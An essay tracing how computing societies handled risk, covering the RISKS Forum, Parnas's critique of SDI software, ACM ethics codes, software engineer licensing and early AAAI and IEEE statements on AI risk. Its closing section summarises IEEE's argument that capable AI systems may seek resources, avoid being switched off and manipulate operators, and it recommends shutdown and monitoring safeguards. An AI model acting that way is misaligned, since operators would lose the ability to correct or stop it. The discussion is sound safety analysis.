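The first issue of the RISKS Forum appeared on 1 August 1985. Readers send in queries, arguments and reports of failures, and the moderator edits them into a digest that anyone can read, member or not. The index in Neumann (1986), *RISKS-1.46*, lists 45 issues in the first six months. Their subjects included false arrests, a computer failure that closed a stock exchange, a bank's $32 billion overdraft and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

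RISKS counts as a warning from ACM because ACM's Council set it up to publicise the dangers of its members' work and put ACM's name on it. But the contributors speak for themselves, so ACM can publish an alarming message without endorsing it. That must have made the forum much easier to approve than a series of official statements.

Peter Denning, who was on the Council at the time, wrote in the forum's tenth-anniversary issue, RISKS Digest (1995), that its backers had worried that a few people would monopolise the discussion or that interest would die within a couple of years. He thought it had instead given designers a solid record of what can go wrong. Another contributor, Karl Reinsch, complained that the forum was preaching to the converted, because most readers were computer professionals while the public still believed the profession's exaggerated claims about computers.

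In *Reflections on Computer-Related Risks* (2008), Neumann wrote that the problems were as great as when he and his colleagues had set out to expose them, and that the same flaws kept coming back. This suggests that raising awareness was not enough.

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, had a different objection, which Neumann ran in the forum's second month. In *The risks of not using some technology* (1985), McCarthy argued that the harm done by not using computers is real but takes imagination to see. Suppose civil liberties objections delay a link between police databases. An officer stops a wanted murderer for a traffic offence but releases him because the warrant is in another jurisdiction, and the man kills several more people. Nobody would report those deaths to RISKS as a computer failure. This is a fair criticism of any list of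 accidents, though in 1985 the computer industry already had plenty of people advertising the benefits.

### Parnas on software for missile defence

More than half of those first 45 issues discussed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". In March 1983 President Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The proposed system would depend on software to detect a missile attack, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had worked.

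The Pentagon office in charge of SDI appointed a panel on the programme's computing, and David Parnas joined it. He was a prominent software engineer who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and had not previously opposed defence work. On 28 June 1985 he resigned, enclosing eight short essays on why SDI's software could never be trusted. They appeared together as Parnas (1985), *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

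Parnas started from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A bridge or an amplifier behaves continuously, so a small change in the load produces a small change in the result, and an engineer who keeps every part within its normal range can rule out surprises. A digital system moves between separate states, and a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different result. Engineers can test every state of a small digital circuit and then build a computer from many copies of it. Software has far more states and very little repetition, so nobody can test every state.

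In practice, he argued, programmers make software reliable by releasing it, finding the mistakes and repairing them. The Navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter to do this, and trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

SDI would have had no such period of repair. No one could test the system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and the war might last only about an hour, too short a time to fix a program. The designers would not know the characteristics of the targets and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of an attack, or which of their own sensors, weapons and communication links would survive. The software would be larger than any yet attempted, and its parts would keep changing.

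The designers also could not count on the system to keep working when parts of it failed. Parnas had seen this succeed only where engineers could predict the likely failures from past experience, the failures were rare and independent, and the system had spare capacity and could tolerate a missed deadline. He thought SDI met none of these conditions.

He then assessed the technologies that people hoped would rescue the project. Better software engineering helped, but it worked best for people who had built something similar before. In 1977 he had begun rebuilding one of the Navy's programs to demonstrate the best academic methods. The job was meant to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. Mathematical proofs of correctness covered only small programs, and all the programs he had seen proved were well under 500 lines. Even a proof for a huge program would show only that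 it matched its specification, and nobody knew enough to write a trustworthy specification for SDI.

The point about size has dated, since researchers have since proved whole operating-system kernels correct. The point about specifications still holds.

Parnas was especially critical of the AI of the day, in which programmers copied experts' rules of thumb and added a new rule whenever the program failed. He called the approach dangerous because the result was poorly understood and "one never knows when the program will fail". He also questioned whether any human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Engineers now train AI systems on data instead of writing rules by hand, but critics still make a similar complaint that failures are hard to predict.

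Parnas claimed that no one would ever have good grounds for believing that the system would work, though he did not claim to know that it would fail. Neither the president nor the public could therefore safely rely on it. In the terms used here, any reassurance about SDI would have been unwarranted, even if the software had worked.

### The replies

The most substantial reply came from the SDI office's own panel, the Eastport Group, led by Danny Cohen. It reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible if the designers chose the right structure. The panel criticised contractors for planning the weapons first and leaving the software until later. It preferred many battle stations that could fight with little central coordination, because a failure in one would not bring down the rest and engineers could learn about the whole system by testing a few.

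This answers part of what Parnas said about size, but does much less to address decoys or the lack of a realistic test. Stations running the same program would also share its errors, so their failures would not be independent.

Defenders also pointed to the telephone network, a huge computer-controlled system that Americans relied on every day. But AT&T had decades of live traffic in which to find its mistakes, and its exchanges were not under missile attack. Even so, in January 1990 a single software error blocked about half of AT&T's long-distance calls for nine hours.

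A third argument was that even an imperfect shield would make an attacker less sure of success. This is probably the best case for SDI, but accepting it means giving up Reagan's goal, because a country that cannot be sure of its shield will keep its missiles.

Finally, some supporters said that the money would produce good research whether or not the shield worked. Parnas devoted his eighth essay to this claim, arguing that military funding of computing research was inefficient and ineffective.

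In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, took a view closer to Parnas's. It saw a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically when first used in a real war. The United States never built the full shield, so the prediction has not been tested.

### What ACM and its rivals did

ACM reprinted all eight essays in its monthly members' magazine, Communications of the ACM, as part of the RISKS Forum. It took no position on SDI.

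An ACM member in Parnas's place would have met the binding duty in the 1972 code just by telling the SDI office what he thought. Parnas chose to go further by resigning and going public.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) campaigned against SDI. Researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto had started the group in 1981 because they feared that computers were making nuclear war more likely. CPSR helped to organise a debate at MIT in which Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum faced Cohen and a colleague, and in 1987 it gave Parnas its first award for social and professional responsibility.

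McCarthy disliked the group's idea of responsibility too. In *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984), he wrote that professionals also had a duty to find ways for computers to improve society and put them into practice, because the organisations that bought computers mostly thought about doing old jobs more cheaply.

ACM's members disagreed about SDI, and some of them worked for defence contractors. An official vote for or against SDI would have put thousands of members' names to a view they rejected. CPSR could speak plainly because people who disagreed with it did not join, but for the same reason a senator who supported SDI could easily ignore it.

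A society whose members disagree can still do more than publish both sides. Members of the American Physical Society were just as sharply divided over SDI, but the society appointed experts to study the proposed laser and particle-beam weapons. In 1987 the experts reported that it would take a decade or more of research just to learn whether such weapons could work. Members did not have to agree on whether the country should want a missile shield, because the society had asked a narrower question.

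ACM could have asked the same kind of question about the software, and it had just declared that the reliability of weapons systems mattered to the public. Leaving that question to individual members avoided conflict within ACM, but when Congress wanted to know what computer scientists thought, it had to decide which of them to believe.

### Safety-related software in Britain

British societies spent these years asking how to ensure that people writing software for trains, aircraft and medical equipment were competent. A government advisory council raised the matter in a 1986 report, and Neumann reprinted the relevant appendix for RISKS readers as *Safety-Critical Software in the UK* (1986). The appendix opened by acknowledging that no software failure had killed or injured a large number of people. But the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine in North American hospitals, had already given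 several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, partly because of errors in its software.

BCS and the Institution of Electrical Engineers (IEE) studied safety-related software together, with funding from the Department of Trade and Industry. Their recommendations had reached a government committee on software engineering by November 1989, according to *Computer Codes* (1989) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The minister, Eric Forth, said the government was trying to anticipate hazards, not reacting to "particular present dangers".

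BCS's own specialists were less reassuring. Martyn Thomas, who chaired its safety-critical systems group, appeared on the BBC's *Electric Avenue* in an item on computer safety in Airbus aircraft and medical devices. Another item in the same programme warned that there were no safety standards for safety-critical software and that lives might already have been lost.

Certification can apply to software, the company that makes it or the people who write it. Of these, Britain made the most progress on software. Malcolm (1988) surveyed how regulators in different industries handled safety-related systems, and leaned towards harmonising their existing practices, with new software standards where appropriate. In June 1990 the government committee published a consultation called SafeIT, which proposed a common framework for such standards (Hansard, *Safety Critical Software*, 1990). That work contributed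 to an international standard, IEC 61508, published from 1998 and still used in many industries.

Certifying companies was more controversial. One critic told The Independent that people thought a company could get the general quality certificate, BS 5750, if it had enough money for consultants. He compared it to a club that brings its members more business, which is close to Larson's account of what professions are for.

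Certifying people took longest. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, commissioned BCS and the IEE to write competence criteria for people working on safety-related systems. The IEE published them in 1999, ten years after the joint study, and they were later rewritten to go with new official guidance, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club. The club, a forum for engineers in the field, started in 1991 with government money and had support from both societies.

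Employers could use the criteria to decide whether someone was fit for a particular job, but the criteria did not stop anyone from doing the work. They might also help an engineer defend a negligence claim. Rowland and Rowland (1995), in *Professional competence in safety-related software engineering*, pointed out that evidence of competence would probably matter to the defence after a fatal software failure. The courts had not yet settled the standard.

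The societies supplied the expertise, and most of the pressure came from the government and the HSE. As with the boiler code, the societies were most useful when a public authority wanted that expertise.

### The code of 1992

ACM adopted its third code in October 1992 and expected every member, including students, to commit to the code's 24 "imperatives", one of which was to avoid harm to others. The guidelines printed with the code went well beyond the 1972 rule. Under them, a member who saw signs of serious danger in a system at work had to report them, and if superiors did nothing, it might be necessary to "blow the whistle". The guidelines also warned that careless reporting could itself do harm, and told members to assess the facts thoroughly first.

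The ACM code also required members to respect their employers' confidences unless the law or another principle of the code released them, so the duty to avoid harm could allow a worried member to speak out. A separate section covered members who ran organisations. ACM thought most codes neglected the duties of organisations, perhaps because those codes were written for individual members.

But the 1992 code had no "paramount" clause like the engineers'. ACM's ethics committee later proposed one for the code of 2018.

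ACM also largely gave up on discipline. It could still expel a member for gross misconduct, but the guidelines described compliance as mostly voluntary. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, who wrote the code, explained the change in *Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making*. Professional associations had traditionally used codes, backed by a review board, to win status or to convince the public that they deserved to regulate themselves. ACM and many others had found such boards hard to run, and concluded that good conduct depended mostly on members' agreement and commitment.

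In *Making a Positive Impact*, its later account of the change, ACM's ethics committee gave a further reason, that specific technical rules go out of date. This is less convincing than the difficulty of enforcement, because the binding rules of 1972 were mostly about honesty, competence and confidentiality. Enforcement was difficult because ACM could not see what happened inside companies and few members had much to lose by expulsion.

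ACM could teach, and the new code suited teaching because lecturers could build classes around its principles and guidelines. But a programmer who followed the advice to blow the whistle took a much bigger risk than she would have by following the 1972 code, and ACM had not promised to help if she lost her job.

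## The dispute over licensing software engineers, 1993 to 2019

In 1992 ACM largely stopped disciplining its members, but a year later it joined the IEEE Computer Society in a project that led back towards enforcement. Their joint committee aimed to make software engineering a recognised profession, with an agreed body of knowledge, a model curriculum and its own code of ethics.

Part of the reason was that nearly every American state has a board that restricts the title "engineer", and programmers had been calling themselves software engineers since the 1970s. Bagert (1999), in *Taking the Lead in Licensing Software Engineers*, thought it inevitable that one of the boards would step in. Many members of the two societies opposed licensing, but if it was coming anyway, the committee gave computing people a chance to influence it.

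### A duty to disclose danger

Donald Gotterbarn led the task force that wrote the code. One member was the philosopher Michael Davis, who treats a code of ethics as an agreement that protects each engineer from pressure. An early draft put the product first among eight principles, but the final version, printed in *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved* (1999), starts with the public, whose health, safety and welfare are "primary" in all of an engineer's judgements. The leaders of both societies approved it unanimously.

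Clause 1.04 requires software engineers to disclose "to appropriate persons or authorities any actual or potential danger" that they reasonably believe software poses to users, the public or the environment. ACM's 1992 guidelines were weaker and stated only that whistle-blowing might be necessary. The threshold in clause 1.04 is low because potential danger is enough, and engineers need not raise it with their employer first. Under other clauses, they may approve software only if they have good grounds to believe it is safe, and they owe an employer confidentiality only as far as the public interest allows. Managers must not punish anyone for raising ethical concerns, and colleagues must support an engineer who tries to follow the code. The three BART engineers could have used all of these clauses.

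The code also introduces the clauses under nearly every principle with the words "as appropriate", and it doesn't specify who the appropriate authorities are. The task force wrote it for anyone who claimed to be a software engineer, including people who belonged to neither society, but the code set no penalties and named no body to hear complaints. The IEEE Computer Society still publishes it in 2026. A state licensing board could have supplied the missing penalties, and by the time the code was finished, one state had decided to license software engineers.

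### Texas acts first

Since 1937, Texas had required a licence for anyone who used "engineer" as a professional title (Bagert, *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers*, 2002). In June 1998 the state's engineering board voted to recognise software engineering as a discipline. This made Texas the first state to license software engineers, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

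The dispute was over the Professional Engineer (PE) licence, which allows its holder to offer engineering services to the public and to sign designs that a state agency has to approve. Under the model law that NSPE promotes, a candidate needs an accredited degree, four years of experience and recommendations from other PEs, and must pass two examinations, one on the fundamentals of engineering and one on professional practice. Most American engineers never apply. In 2001 about 40 percent of civil engineers held the licence, but only 10 percent of electrical engineers did, because nearly all states exempt people employed in industry.

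Some members of the Texas board had expected to treat software as a branch of electrical engineering. Bagert feared that software engineering graduates would have to take the electrical engineers' examination, as computer engineering graduates did in most states. To avoid this, computing specialists joined an advisory committee that drew up the Texas guidelines, and ACM and the IEEE Computer Society agreed to help write the first examination in software.

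### Why ACM withdrew

ACM then began to have doubts. In March 1999 it appointed an advisory panel, which asked the Texas board's representatives why they wanted to license software engineers. They answered, "To assure the public safety." ACM took that answer literally in *Not Now, Not Like This*, a column in its monthly magazine explaining its Council's position.

A licence meant to assure safety implies that the holder can sign off a program as sound, much as a structural engineer signs off a building. That would require a test to identify people whose programs will not endanger anyone, and the panel concluded that nobody knew how to devise one. Structural engineers had building codes, while software engineers lacked even the vocabulary to discuss whether a program's structure was sound. A licence would therefore give the public an assurance that no examiner could check. ACM's help would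 make matters worse, because it would "lull people into thinking we do know how to assure the public safety".

The panel was not unanimous. Some members thought the states would license software engineers whatever ACM did, so it might as well help them do it properly. Others hoped that licensing would force the field to mature. The Council sided with the majority in May 1999 and opposed licensing as premature and ineffective. ACM asked the Texas board to take its name off the board's website. It planned to keep working with the IEEE Computer Society on the body of knowledge, but in June 2000 the Council decided that their coordinating committee was now mainly serving the licensing effort and withdrew ACM from it.

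The Council had also asked John Knight and Nancy Leveson to lead a task force on safety-critical software. Its other members were an expert on certifying aircraft software, a vice president of a company that made implantable medical devices, a lawyer who specialised in software testing and an ethicist. They met the heads of NSPE, the organisers of the PE examinations, safety regulators and supporters of licensing. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) reported the task force's unanimous conclusion that a PE licence would be neither practical nor effective.

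Some of Knight and Leveson's objections applied only to the Professional Engineer (PE) system. The fundamentals examination covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and studying these would leave students little time for computer science. A software engineer might need a licence in every state where the company had an office or sold its product. The examiners took about three years to update an examination, which was too slow for computing, and had switched to multiple-choice questions after candidates sued over subjective marking. Knight and Leveson doubted that such questions could test skill in safety-critical software.

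Other objections concerned the purpose of the licence. The committee defining the body of knowledge had left out the special skills that safety-critical work requires. Examiners set the pass mark at minimal competence, which would do little to make the most dangerous systems safer. Consultants would need a licence, but the people who wrote software for aircraft and medical devices would not, because they worked for companies or the government.

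That last objection is strong, but it is hard to reconcile with ACM's fear of false assurance. If almost nobody in safety-critical work needed a licence, few customers would ever have come across one. The public would have been falsely reassured only if they heard that software engineers now had licences but not that most of those in safety-critical work were exempt. That was possible, but neither Knight and Leveson nor the ACM column offered evidence that it would happen.

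ACM's column pointed out that engineering bodies made money from licensing and accreditation and would see software engineers as a growth area. But licensing could expose ACM's own members to malpractice suits, which American courts had refused to let clients bring against software engineers, partly because the occupation had no licence. Knight and Leveson warned that a licensed engineer might have to pay as much as $50,000 a year for insurance, and that courts and insurers would come to decide what counted as good practice.

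ACM's stand was still unusual for a professional body. Larson's account predicts that an occupation will eagerly accept a state-backed title, but ACM turned one down because it thought the public would trust the title too much. It also rejected the only proposal under discussion that could have taken away a careless engineer's livelihood. Knight and Leveson suggested alternatives, including government regulation and independent inspection of software. Inspection had worked for boilers, but inspectors need rules to apply, and ACM had just argued that software had no equivalent of a building code.

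### The case for licensing

Dennis Frailey, who had co-chaired the joint committee and advised the Texas board, agreed with critics that a licence guaranteed nothing. He added in *Licensing Software Engineers* (1999) that a college degree or a proof that a program is correct does not guarantee anything either. He wrote that medical licensing does not rule out incompetent surgery, but it "certainly improves the odds".

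Frailey was in effect disputing ACM's first premise, that a licence promises safety. Patients do not usually take a surgeon's licence as a promise that the operation will succeed. If people had read a software licence the same way, it would have given them modest and probably accurate reassurance. The Texas board had invited ACM's objection by claiming much more for its licence.

The most prominent supporter of licensing was David Parnas, who in 1985 had argued that nobody could ever justifiably trust the software for missile defence. The two positions are consistent, because a licence certifies a person's competence, and a competent person may still face an impossible job. But he thought most software failures happened because developers had not applied basic, widely accepted design principles, and in many cases had never heard of them.

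By 2002 Canada had begun licensing engineers who specialised in software, with about 300 in Ontario alone. Parnas was not impressed, because most came from related branches of engineering and many lacked the computer science he considered essential. The engineering regulators and the computer scientists had been too busy fighting to agree on what a licensed engineer should know. The quarrel had started at Memorial University of Newfoundland, where the computer science department called a programme "software engineering" without the engineers' approval.

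Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, still wanted licences, but he no longer wanted to base them on a body of knowledge. He thought that body was too large and changed too fast for anyone to agree on, and that much of it concerned tools that would soon be obsolete. Instead, he proposed examining what engineers could do. This concedes part of ACM's case, but it also offers a way to license engineers despite that objection, since a field may agree on a short list of skills when it cannot agree on a syllabus.

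Parnas also insisted on what he called demand-side legislation, a law under which only licensed people may supply certain products or services. Without it, he thought, licensing would hardly matter. He expected some employers to resist because licensed engineers are supposed to put public safety ahead of profit, and people who think their only job is to please the boss are easier to manage. A licence could add to the code of 1999 because an engineer who refuses to approve dangerous software is in a much stronger position if the law prevents the company from giving the job to an unlicensed colleague.

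### Eighty-one candidates

Texas went ahead with licensing without ACM. Until 2006 it would license a software engineer on experience alone, and from then until 2013 candidates had to pass an examination in another branch of engineering. This was close to what ACM had feared, that people would be licensed in a subject they had not been tested on.

NSPE, IEEE-USA, the IEEE Computer Society and the Texas board worked together to create a licensing examination in software engineering. Ten state boards wrote in support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. NCEES, the national council that runs the licensing examinations for the states, agreed to offer it.

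Phil Laplante, who chaired the committee that wrote the examination, had argued against licensing as recently as 2005. He changed his mind partly because he read a history of how American doctors came to need licences. Laplante's *Licensing Professional Software Engineers* (2014) reported that 40 states by then required a licence for software engineers who offered services directly to the public on systems that could endanger it. He expected only a very small percentage of software engineers to need one.

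Twelve people took the first software engineering licensing examination in April 2013, and six passed. According to NCEES, 81 candidates took the examination in its first five annual sittings. In April 2017 there were 15 first-time candidates in software, compared with 317 in chemical engineering and 55 in naval architecture and marine engineering. NCEES reviews any examination that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row. In February 2018 its board decided to drop the software examination after one last sitting in April 2019.

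NCEES's director of exam services, Tim Miller, gave NSPE two explanations. Few software engineering graduates were taking even the fundamentals examination, which comes first, and it was hard to attract candidates when the state boards were not regulating the work. The second is hard to reconcile with Laplante's 40 states. The requirement may have existed in law, but hardly anyone behaved as though a board would enforce it.

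Knight and Leveson had correctly predicted that most software engineers would not need a licence and would see little benefit in a voluntary one. The examination did not settle whether licensing makes software safer, because the authorities never required a licence for safety-critical work.

### Would a licence work for AI developers?

Proposals to license the people who build AI systems have revived the argument. The most detailed is by Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, whose *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) calls for a federal licence for engineers who build commercial AI products. Universities would have to teach them safety and ethics, and a board with public members would decide which jobs counted as AI engineering. The profession would write detailed technical standards, because Sharma finds ACM's code "threadbare" beside the guidelines that doctors use. Engineers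 who broke the standards could lose their licences. According to Fordham, a witness mentioned the proposal at a US Senate subcommittee hearing.

ACM's central premise, that no test can identify the people who will build safe systems, holds at least as strongly for large AI models. Sharma herself writes that even the developers of a finished system cannot explain exactly how it reaches its decisions. An examiner could test candidates on known methods of training and testing a model, but not on how to keep a very advanced model reliably under human control, because nobody has found a way to do that. A licence that seemed to imply its holder could do so would give false assurance in the sense ACM meant.

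Many AI failures are much more ordinary, though. Sharma's leading example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the COVID-19 pandemic to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. One review of 62 models found none fit for clinical use, and reviewers blamed basic errors in training and testing. ACM's dismissal of minimal competence looks wrong in such cases. A licensing examination cannot make up for what the whole field does not know, but it might have stopped some of those developers from selling to hospitals.

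Several other premises are specific to the PE system. A new federal licence would not need a thermodynamics exam or separate approval from every state, and Congress could refuse to exempt employees. The licence would also be easier to enforce for the largest models, which only a few companies can afford to train. But slow updates to the exams would be an even bigger problem in AI than they were in software.

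Sharma would also exempt research from the licence, on the grounds that people in laboratories are not building products for the public. This is sensible for a university, but a company may spend months training, testing and using a powerful model internally before selling anything. If the danger is that people lose control of the model, it could arise in those months.

Knight and Leveson saw malpractice suits as a drawback of licensing, whereas Sharma sees them as one of its main benefits. Her main critic on this point is Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, but in a professional malpractice case it asks only whether the defendant departed from customary practice in the field, so the profession largely sets its own standard. Choi argues in *AI Malpractice* (2024)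 that the law should apply the malpractice standard only to occupations that depend on judgement more than settled science, carry a high risk of harm and provide something essential to society.

He doubts that AI developers qualify. Much of their discretion lies in early choices about the learning algorithm, its settings and the data, and he expects experts to agree on more of these over time. He also did not think in 2024 that AI services had become essential, though that part of his argument weakens as more people rely on them. For now he prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm a system causes even if nobody was careless.

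Sharma replies that a field without agreed standards especially needs a profession to produce them, as some of ACM's panel had argued about software in 1999. Choi's argument is stronger for everyday harm, because if cutting corners were customary, the custom would protect developers who did it. His remedy is weaker for the worst cases. No company could pay for a global catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit would do little to prevent one, while a licence could at least let an engineer refuse the work beforehand.

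An oath alone would be easier to introduce than a licence. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* calls for one, and its author hopes that watching a young engineer take it will feel "as moving, as reassuring" as his son's white coat ceremony at the start of a medical career. But an AI engineer who broke the oath could keep working unless employers chose to enforce it, as BCS wants them to do with registration.

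## First statements on AI risk, 2008 to 2019

The licensing dispute was about software that fails at an ordinary job, such as flying an aircraft or dosing a patient. In 2008 AI researchers, working through the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), took up a different danger, that machines might become too capable for people to control. AAAI is a learned society, founded in 1979, that runs conferences and publishes a magazine. Like ACM, it has no power to stop anyone from building an AI system.

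### The Asilomar panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including the chairs, most of them prominent academic AI researchers such as Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who had popularised the idea that machines would soon surpass people, was not a member.

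AAAI asked the panel to respond to public fears of losing control of intelligent machines and to separate myths from real possibilities. The ideas it had to consider included the "intelligence explosion", which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. If people build a machine that designs machines better than they do, it can design a better one still, and the process may continue without them. AAAI also asked whether researchers needed guidelines and whether autonomous systems needed limits on their behaviour.

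The panel split into groups on control, on nearer-term problems, and on law and ethics. After several months of email and phone calls, 19 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, the conference centre in California where biologists had discussed the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975. The chairs played down the comparison. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments, while AI researchers mostly complained that their field was moving too slowly.

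Horvitz and Selman (2009) published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that August. They wrote that panel members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The members thought the public, futurists and science fiction writers dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked more immediate problems.

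Panel members still agreed that research would be valuable to find better ways of understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion and of the different forms it could take. The chairs expected this work to improve estimates of how likely such an explosion was.

The group on control also suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable. It wanted to teach the public about the promise of AI and turn attention to shorter-term challenges.

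These recommendations are hard to reconcile, because researchers who still had to do technical work to estimate the likelihood of an intelligence explosion were in a poor position to assure the public that it was low. The chairs also did not give the reasons they proposed to share. The closest they came was their remark about disappointing progress, which is a reason to expect the danger later but not to think it will never arrive. They gave no dates or probabilities. In 2026 AAAI's page on the panel still links to the interim report and some briefing slides, but not to a final report.

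The panel handled malicious uses of AI differently. Members worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learned about people over a long period and then secretly acted against them. They knew of no such attempt but recommended investing in defences before any evidence appeared. They did not propose telling the public that the danger was remote.

### Disagreement and second thoughts

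From the start, the panel aimed partly to reassure the public. In the New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said AAAI would eventually have had to make some sort of statement, given the "rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He compared some technologists' ideas to the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. But he also said the panel was looking for ways to steer research away from catastrophe, and the newspaper reported that some experiments might belong in a high-security laboratory. The headline emphasized scientists' worry, which was nearly the opposite of the panel's intended message.

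Members also disagreed more than the phrase "overall skepticism" suggests. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports a conversation with David McAllester, who led the group on control. He would not give a date for machines out-thinking humans, but said it could come within a couple of decades and would "definitely happen eventually". He may have expected people to keep control of such machines, but a member of the public who heard only that experts were comfortable would not have guessed that the expert leading the work on control was sure the machines would arrive.

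Panel members presented their conclusions to AI researchers at a conference in Pasadena that July. The programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists the leaders of the other two groups among the speakers but not McAllester, who may have been busy.

Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, saw the meeting as a reason to speak out more, mainly about the vast amounts of data that companies and governments collect on people's lives. This was a real concern, and also the kind of shorter-term issue the panel wanted to turn the public's attention to.

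Critics who feared a loss of control complained that they could find no published justification for the panel's position. *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman 2012) was reprinted in a book with a friendlier commentary. The commentator thought that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because more and more people would work on it over time, "mostly for happy reasons". The commentator valued continuing discussion and better tools for collaboration between people and computers above other precautions.

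Selman's account changed within about five years. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, he recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and that members had found outside warnings "too alarmist". He reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because neural networks with far more data and computing power had enabled machines to begin to see and hear. Many researchers had given up on neural networks and had not predicted this.

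This evidence, from one of the panel's own chairs, is the most damaging to its reassurance. The experts were reassured partly because progress was slow, and they judged poorly how long it would stay slow. Their scepticism was reasonable as a forecast for the next few years. But the panel suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, with no time limit on the claim, and it had too little evidence for that.

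Selman also explained why AI researchers could not simply copy the biologists. The 1975 experiments posed an immediate risk that laboratories could reduce through physical containment. Restricting AI techniques would be much harder because the same techniques are used in driverless cars and weapons. He thought researchers were more likely to agree on safeguards, such as mathematically proven limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI program to monitor it.

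Horvitz later set up the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University, which commissions a report every five years. In his framing essay, *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control as a subject for research and asked how a dangerous superintelligence might arise and what people could do to prevent it. But he also wrote that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and worried that fear might slow down useful research. He thought the harm from delays in using AI would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised. This view is close to McCarthy's 1985 complaint about the RISKS Forum.

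Horvitz had nevertheless moved some way from the interim report. The panel had proposed telling people that the feared outcomes were unlikely before anyone had studied whether they were. Horvitz now thought that studies might reduce anxiety, either by showing that the outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely. AAAI returned to the subject with a public letter in 2023 and another presidential panel in 2025.

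### IEEE's chapter on superintelligence

IEEE took up the ethics of AI in 2016 through its Standards Association, which produced the Wi-Fi standard. The programme, the IEEE Global Initiative, produced three versions of a long document called Ethically Aligned Design. In a Robohub piece with the same title, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a committee co-chairman wrote that most earlier efforts on the ethics of robots had been national, and that he was delighted to see one with IEEE's international reach.

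More than a hundred people contributed to the draft that IEEE released for public comment in December 2016. One of its eight sections covered the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is capable across a wide range of tasks, and of superintelligence, which would far surpass people. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute led the committee that wrote this section. Both organisations existed largely because of worries about advanced AI. AAAI's panel had regarded people with such worries as outsiders, but IEEE asked them to write this part of its guidance.

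IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) started from the difficulty of specifying what a machine should do. If developers express an AI system's objective slightly wrongly, a more capable system will pursue the wrong thing more effectively. Some strategies, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off, help with almost any objective, so a sufficiently capable system is likely to adopt them without being asked, unless its designers take care to prevent this.

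The committee also argued that developers could not safely put off these problems. Its example was the programming language C, whose designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. This saved memory but left programs open to a type of attack that was still among the most common and damaging decades later. Developers who settle on a way of building AI without thinking about safety may find it just as hard to change.

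The draft advised research teams to build tools for understanding a system's reasoning, test potentially unsafe systems in secure environments, and make sure that operators could shut down or modify a system without its resisting. The committee wanted systems to be "safe by design", meaning that they would be safe without restrictions or monitors if everything went to plan. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators would fail this test even if restrictions stopped it from doing so. The draft still recommended monitors and restrictions as a backup.

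The committee wanted organisations to set up review boards of impartial experts to follow projects from the beginning. Each board would decide in advance which events called for a special review, such as a system far exceeding expectations, rapidly improving itself or failing to accept correction. The committee also recommended that institutions encourage researchers to tell the wider research community, "without fear of retribution", if they thought their laboratory was neglecting safety.

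The last recommendation would have helped the BART engineers, and it was bolder than anything in AAAI's interim report. But the committee addressed it to employers. It did not propose that IEEE help researchers who suffered retribution, for example by lifting the bar on support that a critic had complained of in 2015.

### What survived into 2019

IEEE published a second draft in December 2017, when the programme had more than 250 members and the document had thirteen sections. In its summary, IEEE moved the chapter on AGI under the heading "Future Technology Concerns", together with autonomous weapons, mixed reality and computers that respond to emotion. The chapter's title now referred to "alleged" AGI, and IEEE added "according to some theories" to its warning that unintended behaviour would become more dangerous. IEEE still acknowledged considerable risk from misuse or poor design, and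 judged it likely that developers could not align every kind of AGI with human interests.

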